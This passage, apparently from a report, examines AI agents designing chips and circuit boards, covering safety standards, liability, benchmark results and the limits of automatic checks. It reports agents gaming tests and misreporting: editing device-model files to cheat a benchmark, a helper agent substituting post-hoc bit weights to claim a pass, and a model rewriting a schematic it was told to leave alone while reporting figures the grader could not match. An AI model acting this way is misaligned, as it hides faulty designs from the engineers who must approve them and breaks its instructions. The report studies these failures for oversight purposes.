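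The reply brings the third position close to the first, since acceptance under both depends on the checks a design has passed. But under the tool rules, the company has to argue before release that the checks would catch the kinds of error the agent could make. The checks must also be independent of the agent. If the company relies on a checking tool without verifying its results, it may have to qualify that tool. Qualifying a checking tool is usually far easier than qualifying an agent, because the tool has a narrow job and gives repeatable results.

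Neither TI nor TD measures how often a tool is wrong, which is a weakness in the rules. A synthesis tool and a much less reliable agent could both be TCL1 if equally good checks covered them, although more of the agent's faulty designs would get through. A company using an agent should therefore demand better detection before it claims TD1. It also has to measure whether the agent's RTL has more faults than an engineer's, or faults that are harder to find, because applying the tool rules does not reveal this.

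### AI inside a product and AI that designs one

The AI rules for safety-related products mostly concern AI that runs inside the products. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification, covers the safety of such AI in road vehicles. An example is a neural network that recognises pedestrians, which has to cope with streets its developers never saw. If an AI agent writes the RTL for a steering chip, the chip itself contains no AI. Its circuit does not change after manufacture, and engineers can test it like any other. A pedestrian-detection network would still fall under the AI rules even if engineers had designed every transistor of its chip by hand.

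ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, also discusses AI that helps to develop a safety function, but it sets no requirements. Apart from that, a company using a design agent has to work from tool rules that predate such agents. The current edition of ISO 26262 dates from 2018, and the FAA's guidance from 2022.

Researchers have begun to propose more specific rules. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a way of using language models for hazard analysis, which identifies how a system could hurt someone. The model has to give its confidence and evidence for each hazard, mark every standard it cites as needing to be checked, and recommend expert review. It may never present the analysis as ready for certification. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026) considers the risk of invented content in certification evidence unacceptable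 when a language model works alone. It proposes that the model draw on a database linking each requirement to its implementation, its tests, the resulting evidence and the relevant clause of ISO 26262. That should stop the model from citing tests that do not exist, but a real test could still be a poor one. Both proposals deal with safety documents rather than RTL, which is easier to check than a hazard analysis because engineers can simulate it.

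### The engineer in responsible charge

Professional ethics rules apply to the engineer instead of the tool. In the United States, a licensed engineer who seals a document must have been in "responsible charge" of the work. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) defines this as "being actively engaged in the engineering process, from conception to completion". An engineer who only reviews drawings after someone else has prepared them does not meet this standard.

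NSPE's ethics board applied the definition to AI in a case about an environmental engineer, which NSPE's *PE Matters* (2025) announced in September. NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice* describes how the engineer used AI to draft a report and then to produce plans for changes to groundwater infrastructure. The engineer checked the report carefully against professional journals but gave the plans only a cursory review. The client found that some dimensions did not line up and that safety features required by local regulations were missing.

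The board did not object to using AI drafting tools in itself. It found that the report remained under the engineer's direction and control, although the engineer had uploaded the client's confidential information without permission and left out technical citations. The plans were a more serious matter because the engineer had sealed them without maintaining responsible charge. The board compared using AI to giving a problem to an engineering intern, where the engineer should set guidelines and constraints, challenge the recommendations, and accept the result only after understanding it.

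By this standard, an engineer who first sees a board when it is ready for fabrication is involved too late, however carefully they examine it. One who sets the specification, questions the agent's assumptions and approves the schematic before layout comes much closer to meeting it. State law can require more. *Ethics Program 2026* (2026) summarises a North Carolina rule that requires engineers to have full professional knowledge of the work they certify and the authority to change or reject it while it is in progress. An engineer could reasonably claim such knowledge of a sensor board, but it would be much harder to claim it of a processor that an agent wrote overnight.

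Most people who design chips and consumer electronics in the United States have no engineering licence and do not need one, because most states exempt engineers who work for manufacturers. Licensing applies mainly to consulting engineers, who design the buildings, roads and power systems that the public uses. For that group, ACEC Research Institute's *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026) holds that the licensed engineer remains responsible however a project uses AI. A chip company could adopt the same rule voluntarily, but it would have to give its approvers enough time to follow the design as it develops, which would use up some of the time the AI agent saves.

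### Who is liable when a product injures someone

A company can be liable for injuries caused by a product it sells, whether or not a licensed engineer was involved. Under the EU's new rules, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), an injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. The directive's definition of a manufacturer includes a company that has a product designed by others or sells it under its own name, so a company cannot escape liability by handing the design to an agent. It also cannot limit by contract what it owes the injured person.

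Suppose the regulator on the outdoor sensor board overheats and burns a customer. The company could argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. That test is objective, so the company could not rely on its own agent having missed the fault, and a two-line heat calculation would have revealed it. Some countries do not allow this defence. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it for most products.

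It is less clear whether the agent's provider would also be liable. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that the directive treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers of those systems. The maker of a defective component is liable too, but a component must be part of the product or connected to it, and an agent that only designed the board is neither. The customer might argue instead that the agent itself was a defective product that caused the burn. No court has yet had the chance to decide such a case under the new rules.

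A design firm that sells finished layouts may be more exposed. The directive counts a "digital manufacturing file" as a product if it contains the information machines need to make a physical item, and circuit board files seem to fit that description. According to Legal 500, source code by itself does not count as a product, so a firm that sold only RTL might be in a different position.

These rules protect individuals against death, injury, and damage to private property and data, but a company cannot use them to recover the cost of a re-spin or a recall. They also apply only to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and many countries were late in passing the necessary laws. Reed Smith reported late in the summer that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had passed theirs. Germany published its act on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability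 Act Promulgated* (2026). Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) predicted in November that many countries would miss the deadline, and Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found on 4 December that Ireland had not yet published a draft. In countries that are late, the older national laws remain in force for now. Those laws also impose liability without fault, but they generally make it harder for a claimant to obtain evidence.

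Access to evidence may be the change that matters most to a company using agents. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which could include the agent's logs, the warnings it ignored and the reports an engineer approved. If the company doesn't disclose it, the court will presume the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. German courts can also order disclosure from suppliers and software providers outside the case, although those firms can protect their trade secrets.

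Records of tool qualification could help the company to show that the product was safe or that something else caused the injury, but they would not be a complete defence, because the claimant does not have to prove carelessness. The company may need these records for a long time, since an injured person generally has ten years to begin a claim, and 25 if the injury was slow to appear. Siemens advises companies to make sure that their tool vendors keep qualification evidence for 20 years. But a model provider may withdraw a model within a year or two, after which nobody could run it again to find out how it reached a decision. The company would then have to rely on its saved records of the model's version, instructions and output, and of the results of every independent check.

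## How often agents are wrong, and whether they say so

How closely a company needs to check an agent's work depends on how often the agent produces faulty designs and how often it reports them as good. Suppose an agent produces 100 designs, 30 of them faulty. If it admits that 20 of the faulty ones have failed, the company receives 80 claimed successes, of which 12.5% are faulty. If it admits none, 30% of the claimed successes are faulty. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks marked in a set way, mostly measure how often agents are wrong, and there is much less evidence on how often agents admit it.

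### Writing and repairing RTL

The older benchmarks are no longer very useful for measuring current agents. VerilogEval has 156 small problems, in which a model writes a Verilog module from a short description and a simulation checks whether it works. Zang and colleagues report that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scores about 63%. They compare judging chip designers on such problems to judging aircraft engineers on their paper planes. NVIDIA's CVDP (Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems) followed in 2025 with 783 problems, including some for agents and some about verification and debugging, but each problem is still separate from any larger project. *Benchmarking Agentic HLS Design Tasks With HLS-Eval* (Abi-Karam and Hao, 2026) reports that even open models now solve every simple task in its benchmark once they can run tools. Its tasks use high-level synthesis (HLS), in which the designer writes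 C++ and a compiler turns it into RTL.

Larger blocks are harder, at least for some models. Ding, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Design Better Chips with a Higher Level Abstraction?*, had two agents write the RTL for nine accelerators, such as one that matches stereo images. A design passed if it gave the right answers on a hidden testbench, could be routed on an FPGA and used at most 60% of its resources. GPT-5.6 Sol passed on all nine and Gemini 3.1 Pro on six. When the same agents wrote C++ and a compiler turned it into RTL, both passed on all nine. The evidence is weak, with only one run per task and three failures, but it suggests a company could avoid some mistakes by having the agent write less of the RTL itself.

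The agents also had two advantages that a real project may lack. They received a correct but slow C++ version of each accelerator, so they did not have to guess what the specification meant. They had up to five rounds and saw the results of each earlier round, including whether they had passed the hidden testbench.

Repairing RTL in an existing project is closer to ordinary engineering work. *HWE-Bench* (Cui, Hou and colleagues, 2026) contains 417 bugs that engineers had fixed in six open-source projects. The agent gets a bug report and all the project's files. It passes if a test that failed on the old code succeeds on the repaired code. A language model wrote most of the tests, and people reviewed them.

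The best agent, which ran GPT-5.4, repaired 70.7% of the bugs. It repaired over 90% in three of the smaller projects but only 64% in OpenTitan, a security chip with 1.5 million lines of code. Size explains only part of the difference, because the agent did slightly worse on Rocket Chip, which has 47,000 lines. Many of Rocket Chip's bugs showed up in one module but originated in another. All seven models failed on 45 of the bugs. Engineers had fixed all 45, but the benchmark included only bugs that had been fixed.

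Agents often edited the module where the symptom appeared instead of the one that caused it. In other cases they found the right module but corrected only one side of an exchange between two blocks, or fixed the RTL but not a configuration file that describes the same registers. The Claude agents rarely compiled or simulated anything, so they had little basis for knowing whether a repair worked. These models date from the spring of 2026, and newer ones would probably score higher. But some of the repairs that passed the one test may still be wrong in ways it did not cover.

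A bug report gives the agent a known target, and *CLOSER-Bench* (2026) argues that open-ended goals on the same design can be much harder to reach. *PDAGENT-BENCH* (2026) tested 11 models on 353 physical design tasks and found a large gap between understanding the subject and carrying out the work with the tools. In *AI Agents for Automatic Chip Design from Specification to GDS*, a student project, Rauniyar had an agent take five small designs from specification to layout. Three passed, but a multiplier and a filter failed with 15 and 29 timing violations, meaning that some signals would have arrived too late. The tools reported these failures, so nobody would have mistaken the layouts for finished ones.

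### Writing the tests

Agents do worse when they have to write a complete testbench. Qian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DVBench*, gave agents the specifications of 95 designs but hid the RTL. The agents had to build each testbench in the Universal Verification Methodology (UVM), the chip industry's usual framework, and include a reference model that predicts the correct outputs. The researchers then ran it on the correct design and on ten copies, each with a planted fault. The best agent was OpenAI's Codex with GPT-6 Astra:

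| Requirement | Tasks on which the agent met it (of 95) |
|---|---|
| The testbench compiles | 95 |
| It accepts the correct design | 90 |
| Its reference model predicts every output exactly | 67 |
| It rejects all ten faulty copies | 53 |
| It reaches 90% on four measures of coverage | 35 |
| All of these | 20 |

The headline score is therefore 21%, but the pass mark is strict. On average, the agent's testbenches caught 86% of the planted faults. It would probably do better in an ordinary project, because the agents had no coverage figures, which a verification engineer would normally have, and the best one spent only about 16 minutes on each task. With 95 tasks, the uncertainty range for its score is roughly 14% to 30%, so its lead of one task over the next agent isn't evidence that it is better.

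The result matters most for systems that both design a circuit and write its tests. Ninety of the testbenches ran without errors on the correct design, which the agent could see while it worked. Seventy of the 90 still fell short of some requirement. In 26 of them the reference model was wrong, yet it agreed with the design on the inputs the agent had chosen. For example, an agent tested a serial port by holding each input steady for 64 clock cycles. A faulty version that used the previous cycle's input would give the same answers, because the fault would show only if the input changed between the two cycles.

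Some published pass rates are much less informative because the agent wrote the tests itself. *AgentDV* (2026) reports that, on average across nine designs, 80.9% of the tests Claude wrote passed. On one design, 73% of a Qwen model's tests passed, compared with 36% of Claude's, although Claude's exercised more of the RTL. An agent could raise this kind of score by writing easier tests.

### Analogue circuits and chip layout

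*Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench* (2026) covers an unusually large number of attempts, 2,250, by 15 combinations of model and settings on 50 circuits that chip designers contributed. The agent chooses the transistors and connections, and can run unlimited simulations. A separate program that the agent cannot access then simulates the circuit and checks it against the published specification. The circuit has to pass every check, and some tasks have more than 2,000. The specifications are realistic, but the work stops at the schematic, so the benchmark doesn't test whether the circuits would still meet them after layout.

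Claude Fable 5 passed 78% of its two-hour attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol 68% and the weakest models 8%. The designers dropped tasks that agents solved easily in trials, so these figures probably understate performance on routine circuits. Allowing six hours raised the pass rates of five agents by 14 to 20 percentage points.

The effect of these differences depends on the checks that follow. If a company's checks let through one in every hundred faulty circuits, about 0.3% of the circuits it accepted from Fable would be faulty, compared with about 10% of those from the weakest models.

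Fable and Sol also differed in how consistently they failed. If an agent passes each attempt with the same probability s on every task, it succeeds at least once in three attempts with probability 1 − (1 − s)³ and all three times with probability s³. For Sol, this predicts about 48 tasks solved at least once and 16 solved every time. The actual numbers were 48 and 18, so Sol's failures look largely random. For Fable, it predicts 49 or 50 tasks solved at least once and 24 solved every time, but the actual numbers were 45 and 32. Fable solved many tasks reliably and failed some of the others every time. A company with a dependable check could gain a lot by running Sol again, but without one it would not know which of the three circuits to keep.

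The benchmark did not record whether agents claimed success, but the running times provide some evidence. Failed attempts had a median length of 118.9 minutes, close to the two-hour limit, so in about half of them the agent was probably still working when time ran out and had not called the circuit finished. In the rest it stopped earlier, perhaps because it wrongly believed the circuit met the specification.

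Some agents also tried to cheat while the benchmark was under development, for instance by changing temperature coefficients in the process design kit, the factory's package of device models and rules. This would have made the simulation less realistic without improving the circuit. The developers responded by protecting the kit's files and passing only the circuit to the grader. A company runs the same risk if it lets an agent edit the models or rule files that its checks use.

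Choosing transistor sizes for a fixed circuit is a narrower task. In *AUTOSIZER*, Yu, Torbunov and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 24 such circuits, in which a design is acceptable when every simulated measurement meets its target. They consider language models unsuited to precise numerical optimisation, so their agent decides which sizes to vary and over what range, and conventional algorithms do the search.

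*ICLayout-Bench* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on drawing the layout of a complete transistor circuit. A separate program reran DRC and LVS on the result, then simulated the circuit with the resistance and capacitance of its wiring. A layout that failed any required check scored zero, and a valid one scored up to 100 for its area and electrical performance. The best averages were 80 on 21 tasks from public circuits and 67 on 19 tasks from private designs. The private tasks are more realistic because they come from taped-out designs and use commercial tools.

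These averages are not pass rates. If area counts for a quarter of the score and a layout takes up twice the target area but is otherwise perfect, it scores:

100 × 0.5^0.25 ≈ 84

An average score of 67 could mean that a third of the layouts were invalid, or that nearly all were valid but somewhat disappointing. On one amplifier, five of seven models produced valid layouts. Of the other two, one failed DRC and LVS, and the other passed both but failed when the tool extracted the wiring. The agents could run all of these checks before submitting, so those two could have found out that their layouts were invalid.

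### Circuit boards

Researchers have paid less attention to boards. *PCB-QA* (2026) stated in June that no standard text-based benchmark judged boards at the schematic level, but other groups had already proposed some. One of these, *HWE-Bench* (2026), shares its name with another benchmark. It has 300 tasks in which a model must produce a schematic from functional requirements and datasheets. Software then checks the schematic against fixed rules and simulates it. *PCBSchemaGen* (2026) has two sets of 62 and 165 tasks with commercial parts, and an automatic checker that can identify which pin is wrong. Both are much closer to real work than *PCB-QA*, which consists of yes-or-no questions about design files.

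A separate benchmark, PCBBench, covers placement and routing with 170 samples but does not assess the circuit. Zhang and colleagues' tests of their routing agent also started from a finished schematic. None of these tests follows a board from specification to working prototype, so they would not show how often an agent misreads a requirement, draws a consistent schematic from the misreading and then lays it out perfectly.

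### One converter, designed three times

*The Era of Vibe Tapeout* (Yoshioka, October 2026) gives the most detailed account of agents' mistakes on a single design. Yoshioka had agents running Claude Sonnet 5.5 design an 11-bit analogue-to-digital converter that would take 5.12 million readings a second. The converter compares the input with a series of test voltages, roughly halving the range of possible answers each time. A bank of capacitors produces the test voltages, so the converter's accuracy depends on the capacitors' relative sizes.

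The main requirement was a signal-to-noise-and-distortion ratio (SNDR) of at least 60 decibels (dB). SNDR compares the strength of the signal with everything the converter wrongly adds to it. A perfect converter with N bits reaches about:

SNDR = 6.02N + 1.76 dB

That is 68 dB for 11 bits, so 60 dB gives about 9.7 bits of real accuracy. There were also limits on power and area.

One agent received a version of Yoshioka's own earlier design with the factory's confidential details removed. Another received only the specification. A third received the specification and was told to build and test simple models of each block before designing the circuits. A separate supervising agent recomputed each result from the raw simulated waveforms and reran DRC and LVS. It gave no design advice but could call in a more capable model to help an agent that was stuck.

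| | Reference design | Specification only | Specification, models first |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNDR before layout | 66.0 dB | 61.2 dB | 66.8 dB |
| SNDR after first layout | 57.7 dB | 52.2 dB | 53.9 dB |
| Final SNDR (60 dB required) | 63.7 dB | 59.9 dB | 62.0 dB |
| Area | 0.036 mm² | 0.100 mm² | 0.055 mm² |
| Time to sign-off | 18.9 hours | Not reached | 26.8 hours |
| Extra help | None | Human advice and a helper agent | A helper agent |

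All three circuits met the requirement before layout and missed it afterwards, because the wiring added capacitance that the schematic did not include. The agent with the reference design removed one kind of unwanted resistance or capacitance at a time from the simulation, and traced the loss to wiring that had changed the ratios between the capacitors. It then worked out a new arrangement and predicted 63.9 dB, and the simulation of the new layout gave 63.6 dB.

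The agent given only the specification struggled throughout. Yoshioka gave it four pieces of advice before layout. Afterwards, its own first repairs lowered the SNDR from 52.2 to 47.8 dB. The converter's final SNDR was 59.9 dB with typical transistors, just short of the target. It reached only 55.4 dB with fast transistors, and with slow ones it could not finish a reading in the time available.

#### False passes

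A false pass is a report that a design meets a requirement when it does not. Yoshioka describes several. The largest error came from the agent with the reference design, which reported 66.99 dB after layout when the correct figure was 57.67 dB. Its extraction tool had treated the capacitance between signal wires as capacitance to ground, so the simulation left out the interference between them. The design had more than eight times as much noise and distortion as the report implied. The agent had reported what the tool produced, and an engineer who used the same settings could have made the same mistake. The supervising agent's recalculation and a required investigation of the losses revealed the error.

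In another case, a logic block was missing some connections even though it had passed LVS. An agent also exported a layout file without its ports, the labels that show where the block connects to the rest of the chip.

The remaining example is harder to excuse. Shortly before the deadline, the helper agent on the failing design reported 61.8 dB, which would have passed. Each bit of the converter's output is supposed to have twice the weight of the next, but the helper had replaced these weights with others that it calculated from the layout and chose after seeing the test results. A real chip could not use the new weights without a calibration step, which the design lacked. The supervising agent rejected the change and judged the design on its ordinary output, so the design failed.

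Yoshioka does not say how many times the agents reported a pass correctly, so these cases do not give a false-pass rate. But two of the false reports concerned SNDR, the requirement that mattered most. If the company had relied on the agents' own figures, both failing designs would have appeared ready.

Agents do sometimes reject their own work. Itoh and Kadomoto's agents rejected the processor change that helped only in the short test, then traced the slowdown to a predictor that kept making the processor wait. People had required measurements on a real FPGA board before final acceptance of a change, which probably helped the agents reject this one.

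#### Models that run on a university's own computers

Yoshioka also tested two models that anyone can download, Kimi K3 and MiniMax M3. Confidentiality agreements prevent his university from sending a commercial factory's files to a cloud model, so it would have to run any agent on its own servers. He set six tasks in a commercial 65-nanometre process, and a grader measured the results again without using the agents' reported values.

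Kimi K3 passed five of the tasks, including repairing a faulty amplifier layout and designing an amplifier from a specification. MiniMax M3 passed two. It rewrote a schematic it had been told not to change, and the figures it reported for the amplifier did not match the grader's measurements.

Neither model solved the remaining task, which was to debug a voltage regulator from its symptoms on a board. The regulator sometimes failed to start, its output oscillated under light loads, and the output drooped at full load when the input voltage was low. The circuit had two wrong connections and one wrong value. An engineer at bring-up faces much the same problem, but usually has more than the 90 minutes the models had. Yoshioka expects the most capable cloud models to find these six tasks easy, but he could not test this because the files are confidential.

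#### What the experiment leaves open

The converters were never manufactured, and the simulations left out random noise and device mismatch, the small differences between parts that are supposed to be identical. Mismatch is particularly important here because the converter depends on accurate ratios between capacitors. The design that reached 62.0 dB would fall below 60 dB if these effects increased its noise and distortion by a little over half. The design that reached 63.7 dB could tolerate a larger increase.

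Each condition also had only one run. The reference design probably helped, since the agent given it produced by far the smallest layout with no extra help. But another run without a reference might have succeeded, and another with one might have failed.

### What a working demonstration proves

Fabricating the converter would answer some of these questions about that one design. It would say much less about the agent. The 3/n estimate of the highest fault rate that fits a clean record works only for long records, and for a single success it gives an impossible 300%. After n independent successes, the exact limit p, again with 95% confidence, solves:

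(1 − p)^n = 0.05

The left side is the chance that an agent with failure rate p would succeed n times in a row.

| Designs built, all working | Failure rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

One working design rules out very little except an agent that almost never succeeds. A bound of 5% needs 59 successes and no failures.

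Only separate designs count towards n. The several working computers from Project Speedrun came from one set of files, so they count as a single success, partly owed to the engineer who cleaned up the layout. Verkor's processor doesn't count until somebody builds it. Ten versions of one circuit count for less than ten different circuits, because the agent may be unusually good at that circuit.

The formula also assumes that the developer reports every attempt. If an agent succeeds with probability s and its developer tries k designs, the chance of having at least one success to announce is:

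1 − (1 − s)^k

An agent that works 30% of the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. Its developer would then have a success to announce, as would the developer of an agent that always works, so a single announcement is weak evidence of which kind of agent it is. Without hiding anything, a developer may choose a project that suits the agent or keep the best of several runs, as most people would when preparing a demonstration.

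On the analogue benchmark, MiMo 2.5 Pro, one of the two weakest models, failed in 92% of its attempts but solved eight of the 50 circuits at least once. Its developer could have published only those eight working circuits, each of which passed every electrical check. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly a third of its attempts, but its developer could have shown working designs for 48 of the 50 circuits.

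Benchmarks avoid this problem by fixing the tasks beforehand and counting every attempt, but some exclude easy tasks. A company's own work will usually contain more routine circuits than a benchmark and more failures than a demonstration shows. To find the failure rate on its own work, the company could give the agent the specifications of products it has already built, prevent the agent from accessing the finished designs, and count every run.

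## Whether automatic checks catch the faults that matter

Each automatic check compares the design with something else, such as a list of expected outputs or a factory's rule file. It can catch only the faults that show up in that comparison, so an agent will not find the others by running it repeatedly.

### What a pass establishes

| Check | What a pass establishes | What it takes for granted | A fault that passes |
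|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The outputs were right for the inputs tried | The expected outputs and the choice of inputs | A wrong sum for one rare pair of numbers |
| Coverage | The tests reached the listed code and situations | A complete list, and something else that checks the outputs | Scrambled data in a queue that the tests filled and emptied |
| Formal verification | A property holds for every allowed input | The property and the limits on the inputs | A requirement that nobody wrote down as a property |
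| Equivalence checking | The netlist behaves like the RTL | The RTL and the tool's settings | A wrong condition in the RTL |
| DRC | The layout obeys the geometric rules | The rule file and any exceptions to it | A connector on the wrong edge of the board |
| LVS | The layout contains the schematic's circuit | The schematic | A transistor of the wrong type for its voltage |
| ERC | No pins are unconnected or in obvious conflict | The pin types in the parts library | A regulator set to the wrong voltage |
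| Static timing analysis | Signals on every analysed path arrive in time | The clock speed, the delay models and any exceptions | A slow path that someone wrongly listed as an exception |
| Signal- and power-integrity analysis | Signals and supply voltages stay within limits in the simulated conditions | The electrical models and the workload | A voltage drop under a workload that nobody simulated |

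DRC, LVS and equivalence checking come closest to a full guarantee, because each checks the whole design against an exact reference. A layout that passes DRC will not have two tracks too close together, provided the rule file is right and nobody has waived the rule. But LVS, which compares the layout with the schematic, would have passed the wrong transistor in Intel's 2011 chipset because the two agreed.

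Timing analysis needs more information from people. A signal has to leave one register, pass through some logic and settle at the next register before the clock ticks again:

register delay + logic delay + settling time ≤ clock period

At 1 GHz the clock period is 1 nanosecond, so a path that takes 1.3 nanoseconds fails the timing check. Some slow paths are harmless because the circuit doesn't use their results until one cycle later, and engineers list these as exceptions. If an agent adds the 1.3-nanosecond path to that list to clear its last violation, the tool allows 2 nanoseconds and reports a pass. If the circuit does need the result after one cycle, the chip will store wrong values.

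Power analysis has a similar weakness, because its result depends on which program is simulated. The voltage lost in the supply wiring is roughly the current multiplied by the wiring's resistance. Suppose the gates tolerate a loss of 50 millivolts and the wiring has a resistance of 1 milliohm. A simulated program that draws 40 amperes loses 40 millivolts, and the chip passes. If a customer's program starts all the arithmetic units at once and draws 70 amperes, the loss is 70 millivolts and the gates may become too slow. Signal-integrity analysis, which predicts how reflections and neighbouring wires distort a signal, also depends on its models. Its result can be far off when the model of the wiring is wrong, as with the converter that appeared to reach 66.99 dB.

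### How much an adder can hide

Nobody can test even a 32-bit adder completely by simulation, although it has no memory and does only one job. Two 32-bit operands give 2^64 possible pairs, or about 1.8×10^19. Trying them all at a billion pairs a second would take about 585 years. Verkor's agent tried 918,000 pairs on its floating-point adder, or about one in every 20 trillion.

A small sample can still find common faults. If a fault affects a share p of random inputs, the chance that n random tests will hit it is:

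1 − (1 − p)^n

With 918,000 tests, a fault that affects one input in 10,000 is practically certain to appear. A fault that affects one in a million has a 60% chance of appearing, and one that affects one in nine billion, like the Pentium's, has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance.

It would take about 27 billion random tests to have a 95% chance of hitting a fault that rare. Verkor's adder accepts a new pair of inputs every clock cycle, so at its reported 896 MHz an FPGA could run those tests in about half a minute. Producing 27 billion correct answers to compare with the results would be harder.

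Testers can do much better than random testing by choosing inputs where arithmetic tends to go wrong, such as zeros, infinities and operands whose result falls exactly halfway between two representable numbers. For instance, an adder might mishandle operands that cancel exactly. Random testing would hit that case about once in four billion tries, but a tester who thinks of it needs only one test. *UCAgent* (2026) describes an agent that found three previously unknown bugs of this kind in a floating-point adder, all in how it handled special values in 16-bit formats. Two 16-bit operands give only 2^32 pairs, so a team could also have tested every pair.

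Testing special cases helps only if someone thinks of them. The Pentium's missing table entries did not correspond to any obviously special number, so to target them a tester would have needed to know how the division circuit used its table.

#### What proof adds, and where it stops

In formal verification, a solver compares the adder with a reference formula, much as an equivalence checker compares two versions of a design. A completed proof covers all 2^64 input pairs, so nobody has to choose which ones to test.

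The reference still has to be right, because a mistake in it would affect a proof as much as a simulation. Krishna and colleagues report that their agent wrote its own reference model of the adder in Python, using the NumPy library. The instructions allowed the adder to treat the smallest numbers as zero, which NumPy doesn't normally do, so the agent had to work out where its model should differ from the library.

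Proof also becomes harder as circuits grow. Solvers handle addition well but often have difficulty with multiplication. Each stored bit can double the number of states, so a block with only 100 stored bits can have about 10^30 states. Zheng, Imperial and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification*, name this "state-space explosion" as a main limit on formal methods. When it happens, the tool may run out of time and leave the property undecided, or prove it only for the first few cycles after a reset. Bhadra (2026), in *GateTruth*, compares some designs over 20 cycles, which might not reveal a mistake in a counter that overflows after 256. Engineers can divide the design into smaller blocks, but they must then show that their assumptions about each block's neighbours are true.

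An assertion can also be proven simply because its condition never occurs. For example, an assertion might require the circuit to raise an alarm within three cycles whenever two devices control the bus at once. If the design never lets two devices control the bus at once, the assertion is true even when the alarm is broken. Tools can detect this by checking whether the condition can occur, so a report of proven assertions should include the result of that check.

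### Reaching a state without checking the result

Most of a processor is too complicated to prove correct, so teams rely on simulation and use coverage to decide when to stop. *Specification-Grounded Adaptive Triage and Formal Invariant Exclusion Synthesis* (2026) puts the typical requirement for tape-out at 98% or more on several measures of code coverage. Random tests quickly reach 80% to 85%, and engineers may spend weeks or months on the rest.

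Agents can do some of that work. Vedantam (2026), in *Independent Data-Integrity Verification for LLM-Driven Functional Coverage Closure in Hardware Design*, describes an agent that raised coverage on three small designs from 92%, 89% and 67% to 100%. Larger designs are harder. *Understanding Inference-Time Token Allocation and Coverage Limits in Agentic Hardware Verification* (2026) examined 73 gaps that an agent left in six designs, and attributed 35 to failures of the agent's reasoning. On an Ethernet controller, for example, the agent failed to build the realistic network traffic that the tests needed.

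Tests can reach full coverage without checking the data. If a test fills a queue and empties it, the tool counts both as covered even if the data came out in the wrong order. Vedantam acknowledges that, apart from one test checked by hand, nobody has independently checked the data in the AI-written tests. A separate monitor had already found that Vedantam's own testbench, in use for more than 50 days, read from a queue using the wrong clock and so produced wrong data.

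Coverage can also be a poor guide to where the bugs are. *When Fuzzing Meets Understanding* (2026) describes a test generator that its developers tried on 90 processor bugs. The generator found 5.6% of them when it aimed only for higher coverage, and 61.1% when it also used information about past bugs. The improvement would probably be smaller for faults unlike any that engineers have recorded.

### How many planted faults the tests catch

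A better way to judge a set of tests is to count how many planted faults it catches, which engineers call mutation testing. Sanchez Villalobos, Quinn and colleagues (2026), in *Verify the Verifier*, planted 564 single-line faults in four blocks of the OpenTitan security chip. OpenTitan's own tests passed 241 of the altered designs. Many of these were duplicates, made no difference to the circuit's behaviour or were cases the tools could not settle. Others changed the circuit only in ways the tests never exercised. That left 68 distinct changes that affected the circuit's behaviour during the tests and still passed.

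One block outputs regular pulses. Its testbench compares each pulse with the expected one but discards any pulse with an unexpected period, so it reports a pass even when a fault changes the period. Another block's tests compare the data sent over a serial connection but never check when the chip selects the device at the other end.

Sanchez Villalobos and colleagues ran each test with only one random seed, so a normal test campaign might catch some of the 68. They also left out the faults that the tests never reached, some of which could matter in a product. People wrote and maintained these tests for a serious project, so such gaps in testing are not unique to AI.

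The tests in AI benchmarks can be much worse. Bhadra planted faults in 46 reference designs from RTLLM, a widely used benchmark for AI-written RTL. For 72% of the designs, the benchmark's tests caught fewer than 95% of the faults, and for three designs they caught none. In two of those three, the tests missed even an inverted main output. A model's pass rate on this benchmark could therefore include designs that would fail an adequate test.

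Bhadra's audit of his own benchmark also shows how teams can fool themselves. All 60 sets of tests first appeared to meet the 95% target, but the number fell to 46 after corrections to the method. Seven of the ten sets that Bhadra had revised specifically to meet the target still missed it. An agent told to reach a mutation score could easily have the same problem.

#### Tests and assertions written by AI

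Writing tests is already one of the leading uses of AI in verification, according to Siemens. On the 95 designs in Qian and colleagues' benchmark, the best agent's complete testbenches caught 86% of planted faults on average. Assertions alone have caught a much smaller share. In *AssertLLM2*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked six models from 2025 to write assertions for 83 designs from their specifications. They discarded the assertions that failed on the correct design and tried the rest on up to 20 faulty versions of each design.

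The strongest models wrote valid code about 95% of the time, but the best single run caught only 11.7% of the faults. Combining three runs raised the best result to 18.5%. Many of the assertions were true but weak. For example, an assertion that at most one of eight signals is active at a time may involve a large part of the circuit, but a circuit that always activates the wrong signal will satisfy it.

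When AI adds tests to an existing set, the gain can be modest. *VeriBugBench* (2026) reports that the original testbenches of a group of open-source projects revealed 2,256 of 7,358 planted changes, and that adding AI-written tests raised the total to 2,608. Some of the undetected changes may have been harmless.

Models find more faults when they are given a record of what the circuit did. Sanchez Villalobos and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the specification and a recording of every signal during the passing tests, and asked it to report contradictions. A second step turned these reports into assertions, using extracts of the RTL. The system confirmed 41 of the 68 faults that OpenTitan's tests had missed, compared with 11 when the model wrote assertions from the specification and a list of signal names.

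Of the 167 assertions it wrote, 86 failed on the correct design. The researchers could reject these automatically because they had the unaltered RTL. A real project has no such reference, so an engineer would have to examine every failing assertion and decide whether the circuit or the assertion was wrong. That work may be worthwhile late in a project, when each remaining fault is expensive. A team that let the agent change the design after each failure could break a working circuit.

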